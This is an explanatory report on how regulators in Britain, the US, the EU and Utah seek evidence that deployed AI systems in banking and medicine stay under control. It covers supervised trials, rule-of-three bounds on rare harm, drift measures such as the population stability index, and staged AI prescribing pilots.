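# Showing regulators that a deployed AI system stays under control

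## What regulators ask for and with what legal force

Regulators have begun to ask banks, hospitals, carmakers and many other organisations for evidence of how the artificial intelligence they use behaves in daily work. An AI system here means a trained model together with its inputs, the controls on its outputs, the human procedures around it and the setting in which it is used. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is usually both.

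Suppose a bank uses an AI system to help decide loan applications, and a supervisor asks whether the system is under control. The bank produces its AI policy, the minutes of the committee that approved the launch, and the results of a three-month pilot in which the system mostly agreed with experienced underwriters. The supervisor then asks how many applicants the system turned down last month, how often loan officers overrode its recommendations, and whether any measurement crossed a preset threshold that required someone to act, and if so, who acted. The bank cannot answer from these documents, because the policy covers what staff should do and the pilot ended before last month began.

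Supervisors have started asking banks questions of this kind. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators were raising AI in routine bank examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three top US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced models, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. That account relies on unnamed sources, but published documents are consistent with it. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

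### Sustained control, accountability and observable behaviour

These questions reflect an expectation of sustained control, accountability and observable behaviour. No statute or rulebook joins these three parts under one name. The combined phrase summarises a trend across regulators, and a lawyer could not cite it as a legal test.

Sustained control is the continuing ability to keep a system within set limits, to notice when it leaves them, and to correct or stop it. The lender might limit the share of applicants the system declines in each age group and have someone compute that share every week. If the share goes over the limit, the lender might send more cases to loan officers or go back to the old scorecard. This ability has to last beyond the launch. A bank may have it in the first month, while the project team is still together, but no longer have it in the fourteenth.

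Accountability means that an identified person or body must explain the system's behavior and bear the consequences. A committee that dissolved after approving the launch does not qualify, and neither does a supplier that the supervisor has no power over.

Observable behaviour is what the system does in live use, as the organisation records and measures it, rather than the behaviour its documents specify. Some of it is easy to see, such as the number of refusals. Judging whether those refusals were right is harder because it requires ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome to compare an output with. A lender, for example, learns months later whether a borrower repaid, but never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

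Each part is weak without the others. A bank can have an excellent dashboard that nobody has the authority to act on, or it can name a senior executive as owner of the system and send that executive no figures. In either case it has something to show an examiner without having the system under control.

Product regulators use their own terms for much of the same work. Post-market monitoring is the planned collection and analysis of data on a system's performance after a company sells it or puts it into use. A serious incident is a malfunction or harm severe enough that the law requires a report to an authority. Some organisations also write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system ("declines stay within the agreed range") to the evidence for it.

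### Where the wording comes from

Talk of "observable" behaviour owes a good deal to a British summary of feedback, whose status readers easily mistake. In April 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, proposed AI Live Testing, a form of supervised trial in which a system is used for a limited time on real or realistic cases. That September the FCA published the replies in its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), also known as FS25/5. One benefit respondents saw was that assurance would rely less on fixed documents and more on "observable system behaviour under stress".

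The phrase is quoted or closely condensed from the responses. The FCA explained that it used respondents' text where feasible, and that the document does not set out its own views or policy on AI in financial markets. It is therefore a misreading to quote the phrase as an FCA requirement. Of the 67 responses, 52 came from organisations that the FCA does not regulate, including consultancies, AI specialists and vendors of compliance technology. Some of these firms would gain commercially if regulators came to expect more testing, though that does not make the idea wrong.

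QA Financial, a trade publication for software testers in banking, makes the broader claim that regulators across jurisdictions want firms to show that AI systems are "controlled, testable and accountable in practice". This is a journalist's generalisation, and the publication's readers stand to benefit if it is true. The same article quotes Ed Towers, the FCA's head of advanced analytics and data science, who said that the authority broadly defines an AI system as the model together with its deployment context and core risks, governance and human involvement, evaluation techniques, and input and output controls. Under that definition, evidence about the model alone would leave out most of the system.

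Among regulators' own documents, the nearest to covering all three parts is a framework that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued for its examiners in November 2026. The OCC announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order of that autumn, the agency uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and fraud filters as well as anything more advanced. The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars (OCC, 2026). Under "oversight", examiners consider who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. Under "resilience", they consider the bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from failures. Under "assurance", they look for evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively", which extends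 the inquiry past the date of approval.

### Why approval before launch is not enough

Testing before launch is still necessary, and nobody in these debates proposes dropping it. But it is not enough, because several things that determine how a system behaves are not yet settled on launch day.

Almost all respondents told the FCA that AI systems are probabilistic, meaning that the same input does not always produce the same output, so a test only samples a system's behaviour. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 independent test cases and sees no harmful answer. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a system handling 200,000 cases a month would produce about 600 failures a month. The calculation also assumes that live cases resemble the test cases, which is the assumption most likely to fail. A few respondents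 warned that a model's actual behaviour can differ greatly from its behaviour in earlier tests, even when that behaviour had been validated.

Drift is a common cause of such a gap. It is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the right outputs. A lender's data changes, for example, when it starts to attract younger applicants than those in the training data. The relation changes when interest rates rise and an income that used to signal a safe borrower no longer does. Respondents said that drift can make performance increasingly erratic, even though the model may be exactly the one that the committee approved.

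Many deployers rent a large model from a supplier or buy a product that contains one, and respondents pointed out that suppliers continuously update large models without the user seeing it. The version that was approved may therefore no longer be the one running. Suppliers may also be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error, which leaves the deployer to infer a change from the outputs. Some firms have responded by using only internal models, giving up some capability so that they know what they are running.

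People also find new uses for AI tools, so one that a bank approved for summarising customer letters can end up drafting the replies. The OCC noted in its framework that banks continue to deploy AI in use cases "not previously contemplated", and gave this as a reason to keep revising the framework. Firms also often evaluate a model in a single setting and then chain it with others in an automated workflow, where one model's small error becomes part of the next model's input.

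A fair objection is that if no amount of prior testing suffices, a firm may never know when it is allowed to start. Respondents complained to the FCA that readiness is subjective, since it is unclear whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is needed, and whether the system has to match a human or beat one. One firm had faced an expectation of near-perfection that no human process could satisfy. Continuing evidence partly eases this difficulty, because a supervisor who can see what a system does each month, and who trusts the bank to stop it, has less reason to demand certainty on the first day. But this only works if the monitoring can catch a failure early, which it may not do for slow outcomes such as loan defaults.

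### Statute, guidance and voluntary schemes

How much an organisation must do depends on the legal form of the request. An organisation that breaches a statute can be fined or ordered to withdraw a product. A regulator usually cannot punish a firm just for departing from supervisory guidance, but it may treat the departure as a sign that the firm is failing a binding general duty, such as the duty to run a bank soundly. An organisation faces no penalty for staying out of a voluntary scheme.

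The US banking agencies have deliberately moved towards the weak end of this range. Since 2011 their guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models, had shaped how American banks validate and monitor quantitative models. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and a parallel OCC bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin states that it contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence) because they consider both too new and fast-changing.

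The November framework is the OCC's response to that gap, and the agency describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. It too imposes no requirements. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it establishes no supervisory expectations for banks. The wording supports this reading: control intensity "could" rise with the consequences of failure, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Still, a bank that has read its examiner's questions will probably prepare answers to them, so the framework's practical influence is likely to exceed its legal force. The document is only a month old, so there is no examination record to confirm this.

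In Britain the binding rules are general. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023 for products on sale, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whatever technology they use. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) adds examples of good and poor practice. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for agentic AI that also address technology providers and social media platforms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, relies on a supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23.

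Outside British and American finance, regulatory requirements and guidance vary more in form. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began with voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and later consulted on fuller guidelines for managing AI risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can draw on device law that long predates modern AI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to make safety disclosures and report incidents.

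| Regime | Whom it addresses | Since when | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers, with the most duties for high-risk systems | In stages from February 2025; main high-risk duties from December 2027 | Statute, with fines |
| UK FCA | Firms it authorises | Consumer Duty from July 2023; AI practice examples and agentic AI expectations from October and November 2026 | Binding general rules; AI publications are not rules; live testing is voluntary |
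| UK PRA, SS1/23 | Banks with approval to use internal models for capital | May 2024 | Supervisory guidance |
| US banking agencies, model risk | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets; generative and agentic AI excluded | April 2026 | Guidance, expressly unenforceable |
| OCC examiner framework | The agency's own examiners | November 2026 | Guidance to examiners; no new duties for banks |
| Singapore's MAS | Financial institutions in Singapore | Principles from November 2018; consultation on AI risk guidelines from November 2025 | Voluntary principles; MAS guidelines are not law but can affect its view of a firm |
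| US FDA | Makers of medical devices, including AI software that counts as a device | Device amendments of 1976; provision for pre-agreed changes from December 2022 | Statute and regulations; AI guidance is non-binding |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 2026 | Statute, with civil penalties |

### The EU timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act is the broadest statute in the table, and its dates have changed. High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, including employment, education, law enforcement and, as the National Law Review noted, credit assessment. Annex I covers AI that is part of a product already under EU safety law, such as a medical device. Banks have reason to check the list itself, because the Act's entry on creditworthiness expressly excepts systems for detecting financial fraud, which QA Financial counted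 among the high-risk uses.

The Annex III duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Three and a half weeks before that date, legislators adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
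| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; market surveillance authorities gain enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-made non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

In December 2026, a European bank that scores borrowers with AI does not yet have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) observed that enforcement of the provisions that already apply can begin in practice once member states have set up their market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products on sale.

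The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally referenced, is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. By the October 2026 update, they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Without the rest, a provider has to work out for itself what adequate accuracy or human oversight means and defend that reading to an authority.

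The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which define high-risk systems, set requirements for them, and impose duties on their providers and deployers. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is in a different chapter and kept the August 2026 date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define that class are among those postponed. On the most natural reading, an authority can enforce little under Article 72 before December 2027.

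The amended Article 111 also gives a concession to systems already in use. Operators of a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. According to the recitals, one lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore sell its first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and go on selling the unchanged design in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. How long a vendor keeps the exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. A vendor that regularly retrains its model may lose it early, while one that freezes the design can keep it, even as drift makes the system less reliable.

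## What a supervised trial shows and what it leaves open

A supervised trial gives a regulator a record of an AI system handling real cases, which policies and committee minutes cannot provide. The FCA describes its version, AI Live Testing, as the first of its kind in the financial sector. Firms use a system with real customers while FCA staff and Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI, advise on how to evaluate it.

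### How AI Live Testing works

The entry conditions favour firms that are nearly ready to launch. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, issued in January 2026, an applicant must have a working proof of concept that it plans to deploy within a few months. It must have identified the risks specific to its AI and done some testing, and it must be able to show how it would test the model live against those risks. The use also has to matter to customers or markets, so a tool for the firm's own HR department may not qualify. A panel of FCA staff then chooses among the eligible applicants, looking for a mix of large and small firms and for uses that are new to the market.

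In the discovery phase, the firm explains what it wants the system to achieve, who oversees it, how it works and which outside suppliers it depends on. The firm and the FCA then agree on the main risks and on safeguards for the live period. For a lender, one risk might be that the system turns down too many creditworthy applicants from one region.

The next stage is framework validation. The FCA assesses the firm's plan for testing and monitoring, including its guardrails, data and timetable, and how well it addresses the risks identified during discovery. Despite the stage's name, the FCA does not declare the model itself valid.

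In the last phase, system testing, the firm runs the system in the live market and monitors it against the agreed risks and metrics. The firm and the regulator evaluate the findings together, and the FCA may ask to see monitoring information. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) was firmer and expected participants to share the relevant data, along with documents such as records of model tests. It also gave examples of what a lender might measure, such as approval rates and loan terms across demographic groups and regions, and default rates in economic upturns and downturns. Each cohort tests for about six months, a period that will rarely include both an upturn and a downturn.

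Seven firms joined the first cohort, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. In spring 2026 the FCA (2026) named eight firms for the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Scottish Widows, a pensions and insurance company, is in both. The second cohort began testing in April and is due to finish by the end of the year. The uses being tested include investment support, payments made by AI agents and the detection of money laundering. The FCA first planned to publish an evaluation in spring 2026, then moved it to late 2026, and now expects to publish it in the first quarter of 2027. It has already drawn on the trials for its October 2026 examples of good and poor practice, but outsiders don't yet have an overall account of how the tested systems performed.

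Even a good result will have limited legal meaning. Under its terms, Live Testing is exploratory and excludes AI auditing, technical certification and compliance with other regulatory frameworks. Towers and Mueller, in *AI Live Testing*, a 2025 post on the FCA's website, added that the scheme has no supervisory or enforcement function and that approving AI models is outside the regulator's remit. A participating bank can therefore show an examiner what it measured, but it cannot say that its system passed. The FCA may also give a participant individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule for it, but a waiver changes the firm's obligations and is not a finding that the system is safe.

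### Sandboxes and real-world testing

Regulators use the word "sandbox" for several different arrangements. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox serves firms at an earlier stage, when they are still working out whether an idea is feasible. It gives them computing power, technical support and synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones). The second cohort was also due to get access to Anthropic's Claude AI models in July 2026, according to Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox to expand AI testing* (2026). Work on synthetic records can show that a fraud detector runs and finds the patterns its designers put into the data, but not how real fraudsters respond to the detector.

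Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires sandboxes in every member state, and the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for them to 2 August 2027. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains, such a sandbox lets a provider develop, train, test and validate a system before it reaches the market, for a limited time and under an agreed plan that may include real-world testing. Participation is voluntary, and any provider may apply, whether or not its system is high-risk. The results can carry more legal weight than those of Live Testing, because the authority writes an exit report that the provider may use to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

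Article 60 covers real-world tests of Annex III high-risk systems outside a sandbox. Under the Act's original 2024 text, the provider needed an approved plan and, generally, the informed consent of the people involved. It also had to be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test could last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The 2026 amendments widened the scope for real-world testing and added Article 60a. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that a provider cannot avoid these rules by labelling a product "beta", because the Act's exemption for testing before market launch does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

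These protections make sense for the people in the test, but they affect the evidence, because people who agree to an experimental assessment of their job application may differ from those who will later have no choice about it.

### How a trial differs from continuing operation

| | Supervised trial | Continuing operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Selected customers or a capped volume | Whoever arrives, including people and uses that nobody planned for |
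| Duration | Months | Years, through changes in the economy and the customer base |
| Staff attention | A project team, often with the regulator and outside specialists watching | Staff who have other work and who change jobs |
| Version | Usually held steady, or changed by agreement | Repeated updates by the firm and its suppliers |
| End | Agreed in advance, with the old process still in place | None planned, and stopping interrupts a service |
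| Success | The firm completes the test and learns about the risks | Harm stays within limits each month, and someone acts when it does not |

Some of these differences come from measures that protect customers. The FCA's 2025 proposal suggested that a lender could limit the number of loans during testing or add human oversight. If the extra loan officers catch nine out of ten of the system's bad recommendations, a firm that counts only customer harm will underestimate its errors tenfold. The firm can avoid this by recording each recommendation before anyone corrects it. Even then, it will not learn whether the same officers could keep up with twenty times as many cases.

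Evidence from a trial is also specific to the version the firm tested. The FCA's terms tie participation to one use and require a firm to discuss any material change to it with the regulator. This gives participants a reason to keep the system stable during the six-month trial. Once the trial ends, updates resume, and each one makes the results a little less informative about the system now running.

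The trial's agreed end also matters for a practical reason. During the trial, the bank still has its old scorecard and underwriters who know how to use it, so the AI system is easy to switch off. Three years later those underwriters may have left, so a successful shutdown in month four is weak evidence that the bank could still manage one by then.

A trial programme can also succeed even if one of its systems later fails. The FCA proposed judging Live Testing partly by the number of firms that applied and completed tests, the types of model and any evidence of good outcomes for consumers. Those are reasonable ways to judge a programme, but they do not establish whether a given lender's system is still under control a year after the programme ended.

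### What a clean trial says about rare harm

The 0.3% ceiling for 1,000 clean test cases came from a short calculation that applies equally to live trials. Suppose a trial covers 2,000 cases and nobody records a harmful event. Let p be the true chance of harm in any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run of n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

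(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For 2,000 clean cases, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At a million decisions a year, that rate would mean 1,500 harmful events. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the trial alone cannot rule out a true rate of zero.

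If the true rate of harm is one in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 cases has about an 82% chance of finding no harm, yet the system would harm about 100 people a year at full volume. To lower the ceiling to ten people a year, the firm would need 300,000 cases without harm, which would take 75 years at 2,000 cases every six months.

The bound for any subgroup is much weaker. If only 100 of the 2,000 customers were over 75, finding no harm among them is still consistent with a harm rate of about 3%.

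All of this rests on assumptions that real trials often fail to meet:

- **Cases are independent.** If the 2,000 cases came from 200 customers with ten transactions each, and the system treats all of a customer's transactions alike, the sample is closer to 200 and the bound rises to 1.5%.
- **Staff recognise every harmful event.** If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.3%, or 3,000 events a year.
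- **Trial cases resemble later ones.** A lender that tests on existing customers learns little about strangers.
- **The rate stays constant.** The calculation treats p as a single fixed number, both during the trial and afterwards.

Drift breaks the last of these assumptions, and often the one before it. Suppose the true rate of harm during the trial is 0.02%, which gives about a 67% chance of a clean result. Interest rates then go up, and the rate of harm climbs to 0.3%. The system now harms 3,000 people a year, twice the ceiling that the trial seemed to establish. The arithmetic was correct, but only for the conditions of the trial. A larger trial would not have helped, because only cases from after the change provide evidence about the new rate.

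### Utah's staged release of an AI prescriber

One response is to reduce supervision in steps instead of ending it on a single date. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that the system works from basic health information and photographs of the patient's face, and refers cases needing anything other than a topical treatment to human clinicians.

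The legal basis is Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract between that office, the state's licensing division and the company. It relaxes specified rules for twelve months, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring, and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Like the FCA's terms, the agreement states that participation does not amount to approval.

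ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages, based on the company's announcement. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation to a clinician. Moving up a stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot start before late December 2026.

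The table gives the chance that reviewers encounter at least one error of a given frequency at each stage, on the generous assumption that they recognise every error. It treats 500 as a running total, which leaves 400 patients for the second stage, and assumes 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third.

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Error in 1 of 20 cases | Error in 1 of 100 | Error in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
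| Approval in advance | 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| Review afterwards | 400 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 33% |
| Monthly 10% sample | 100 a month | 99% | 63% | 10% |

Having physicians approve prescriptions in advance can therefore expose common mistakes, such as a cream that is too strong for sensitive skin, before anyone is hurt. For the same reason, an absence of adverse events at this stage reflects the system and two physicians working together. How often the physicians agree with the system is a more useful measure of the system itself, though it is imprecise in so small a group. If they agree with 95 prescriptions out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

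The second stage is the first real test of the system without human approval, because patients receive prescriptions that no doctor has checked. A patient may use a faulty prescription for a week before a physician sees it. Slow failures are harder to catch because acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so eight weeks may be too short to tell whether a patient got the right one.

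The sampling stage is the weakest at catching any individual mistake, but it is the only one that can continue long enough to detect drift, and even then small declines are hard to see. If true agreement slipped from 95% to 92%, the expected number of disagreements in a sample of 100 would rise from five to eight. A month with eight or more disagreements would happen about one time in eight even if nothing had changed, so staff would need to combine several months of samples before drawing a conclusion. The extra review of side effects helps with harm that patients report, but it does little for someone whose rash was never acne and who stops using the app.

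Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That testing may well have removed many obvious faults, but it could not include what real patients do with the medicine, which is one of the things the pilot is meant to find out.

### Agreement with physicians as a measure

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions, shows how much depends on the measure chosen. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

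ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reported that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's renewal decisions, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed them. The system did not improve between the two figures. If only the disputed decisions got a second review, the second physician agreed with the system on about two thirds of them. The second figure would meet a 95% threshold like the one in the acne pilot, but the first would not. An agreement threshold therefore means little until the parties decide whose judgement counts and what happens when doctors disagree.

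Physicians also considered only 69% of the system's referrals to doctors appropriate. The rest reflected deliberate caution, which is probably the safer error, but each unnecessary referral takes up physician time that the pilot is supposed to save. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, which is encouraging, though as with any clean record, how much it shows depends on the number of cases.

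The reporting duties are more detailed than in many commercial pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly counts of accepted and denied requests, the rates at which physicians agreed with each, and excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. Separate figures for acceptances and denials are particularly useful because a system can have a high overall agreement rate by getting easy renewals right while mishandling refusals. Doctronic must also report complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of. Either party may end the arrangement at any time.

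### Why regulators run trials anyway

Without trials, many systems would never produce evidence. Firms told the FCA about "proof of concept paralysis", in which a pilot shows technical merit and then stalls because of regulatory uncertainty or a shortage of skills. Some hesitated to be the first to use AI in a sensitive area. A trial with entry conditions, agreed measures and a decision date gives such a firm a way to move beyond the pilot stage, but only if somebody makes the decision. Utah's acne agreement allows extensions, and if sponsors keep extending a trial, it becomes an indefinite pilot under a regulator's supervision.

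Regulators also learn from trials, since they often know less about AI in their sector than the public might assume. In *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, Nassr and Mueller (2026) note that limited data on how financial firms use AI makes the associated vulnerabilities harder to monitor. Mueller works on AI strategy at the FCA and so has a stake in its trials, but the gap in data is real. The EU Act requires reports on its sandboxes, including lessons and, where relevant, recommended rule changes. Utah intends to present its findings to legislators, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

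After Utah's medical board objected to the prospect of the Doctronic system authorising refills independently, the state's Department of Commerce promised in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. The head of the state's AI office told KSL that board members then helped develop the acne pilot.

The people who supervise a firm do not automatically see what the regulator learns from a trial. Respondents had asked the FCA to keep Live Testing separate from its supervisory work, and a few wanted a safe harbour for firms that disclose failures. There is a good argument for this, since a bank that expects punishment will bring only its safest system and report only its best results. But separation means that a supervisor who later examines the same bank may have to ask for the evidence again.

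A firm can make that second request easier to answer if it treats the trial as the start of its monitoring. Under the FCA's proposal, participants would set up systems to track key metrics beyond the test period and keep a history of version changes. A lender might finish a trial with approval rates for each age group, a record of the model version that produced them, and a stop procedure that staff have rehearsed. In month fourteen, it can compare new approval rates with that baseline, and someone will know how to switch the system off.

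## Measuring how a system behaves in use

A baseline from a trial is useful only if someone keeps measuring the same things afterwards. Banks have done this for longer than most organisations because their supervisors asked for it long before generative AI reached the market.

### Bank guidance and the AI it covers

In their 2011 guidance on model risk (SR 11-7), the Federal Reserve and the OCC listed three core elements of validation: checking that a model's design and assumptions make sense, monitoring the model in use, and analysing outcomes by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. The guidance had no minimum bank size, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026).

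The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, keeps all three elements. If a scorecard predicts that 4% of new borrowers will default within a year, outcomes analysis compares that figure with the share who did. Ongoing monitoring can start sooner, because it includes watching for changes in products, clients or markets that could make the model unreliable, such as a surge in self-employed applicants. If performance stays outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. It can also apply an overlay, which is a manual correction to the model's output.

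The agencies set no numerical limits. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but under the new text the timing depends on the model's nature, its importance and the availability of new data. The same principles apply to vendors' models. A bank that cannot see a vendor's code can still compare the vendor's scores with its own customers' repayments, so the vendor's secrecy does not excuse the bank from measuring how well the model performs.

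The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the principles, but state in a footnote that the principles do apply to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". The principles therefore cover a machine-learning credit score but not a chatbot that explains the score to the applicant. The agencies expect the bank's own risk management to determine the controls for the chatbot. They also promise that nobody will be criticised for non-compliance, but add in another footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

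In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. The OCC's November framework for examiners has a component on performance monitoring (OCC, 2026).

Britain's SS1/23 takes a similar approach to monitoring. The PRA expects banks to measure a model's performance against thresholds based on the tests they used in development. But SS1/23's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a system that writes text, whereas the American definition is limited to "quantitative estimates". A British bank within the scope of SS1/23 would therefore find it harder to argue that its chatbot is not a model.

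Methods for measuring generative systems are also much less settled than methods for scorecards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on three workshops in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It concluded that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology were still at an early stage. The report catalogues problems that practitioners raised, so it cannot establish how common each one is, and its literature review stopped in June 2025. Many of the problems also affect ordinary credit models.

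### Changes in inputs and scores

A lender can measure four broad things, and they become available at very different times.

| Measurement | Example for a lender | When the figure is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Applicants' ages, incomes and debts | At once | Whether decisions are right |
| Outputs | Scores, refusals, the text of letters | At once, though checking text takes people | Errors that stay constant |
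| Outcomes for people | Defaults, complaints, successful appeals | After weeks or years | What would have happened to declined applicants |
| Differences between groups | Approval and default rates by age | At once for approvals, much later for defaults | Small groups, and groups the lender has no data on |

Banks often summarise a change in inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into bands, then compares each band's share in a baseline period, e, with its actual share now, a. The index is a sum over all the bands:

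PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

No term can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign, so a band that grows cannot cancel out a band that shrinks. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 is worth investigating, and anything higher indicates a major shift.

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three bands by predicted risk.

| Risk band | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
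|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The total is well below the usual alarm threshold of 0.1, yet the top band has grown by half. If the lender declines everyone in that band, it now turns away 3,000 of every 10,000 applicants instead of 2,000. The index is designed to measure how far the whole distribution has moved, regardless of which band leads to a refusal. A lender that cares about refusals should set a separate threshold for the refusal rate, say 25%, which this change would have crossed.

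The rule of thumb also doesn't account for the number of cases. For small shifts, multiplying the index by the number of current cases gives roughly the chi-squared statistic, a standard test of whether two distributions differ by more than chance. With 10,000 applicants, the shift above gives a value in the hundreds, and anything above about 6 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the change is certainly real, whatever its size.

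With few cases, the index can signal a change when none has occurred. Suppose a small lender uses ten equal bands and has 100 applicants a month. Even if nothing changes, its index will average about 0.09 against a large and reliable baseline, and it will exceed 0.1 in roughly one month out of three. Staff who receive that many false alarms may soon stop investigating them. The lender could reduce them by using fewer bands or pooling several months.

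No version of the index can detect drift in which the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed. If applicants have the same incomes and scores as last year but more of them fail to repay, the PSI is still zero.

### Outcomes for people and differences between groups

To find out whether the decisions were good, the lender has to look at what happened to people afterwards. Defaults are the obvious measure, but they mainly capture the lender's losses. To measure the effect on customers, the lender could also track how many borrowers fall into serious hardship and how many declined applicants appeal and win.

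Complaints arrive sooner, but they come from an unrepresentative group. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Others never report a problem because it is too much work or they do not know they can. A fall in complaints could mean the service has improved, or the complaint form has moved to a page that is harder to find. Calling a random sample of customers costs more but avoids much of this problem.

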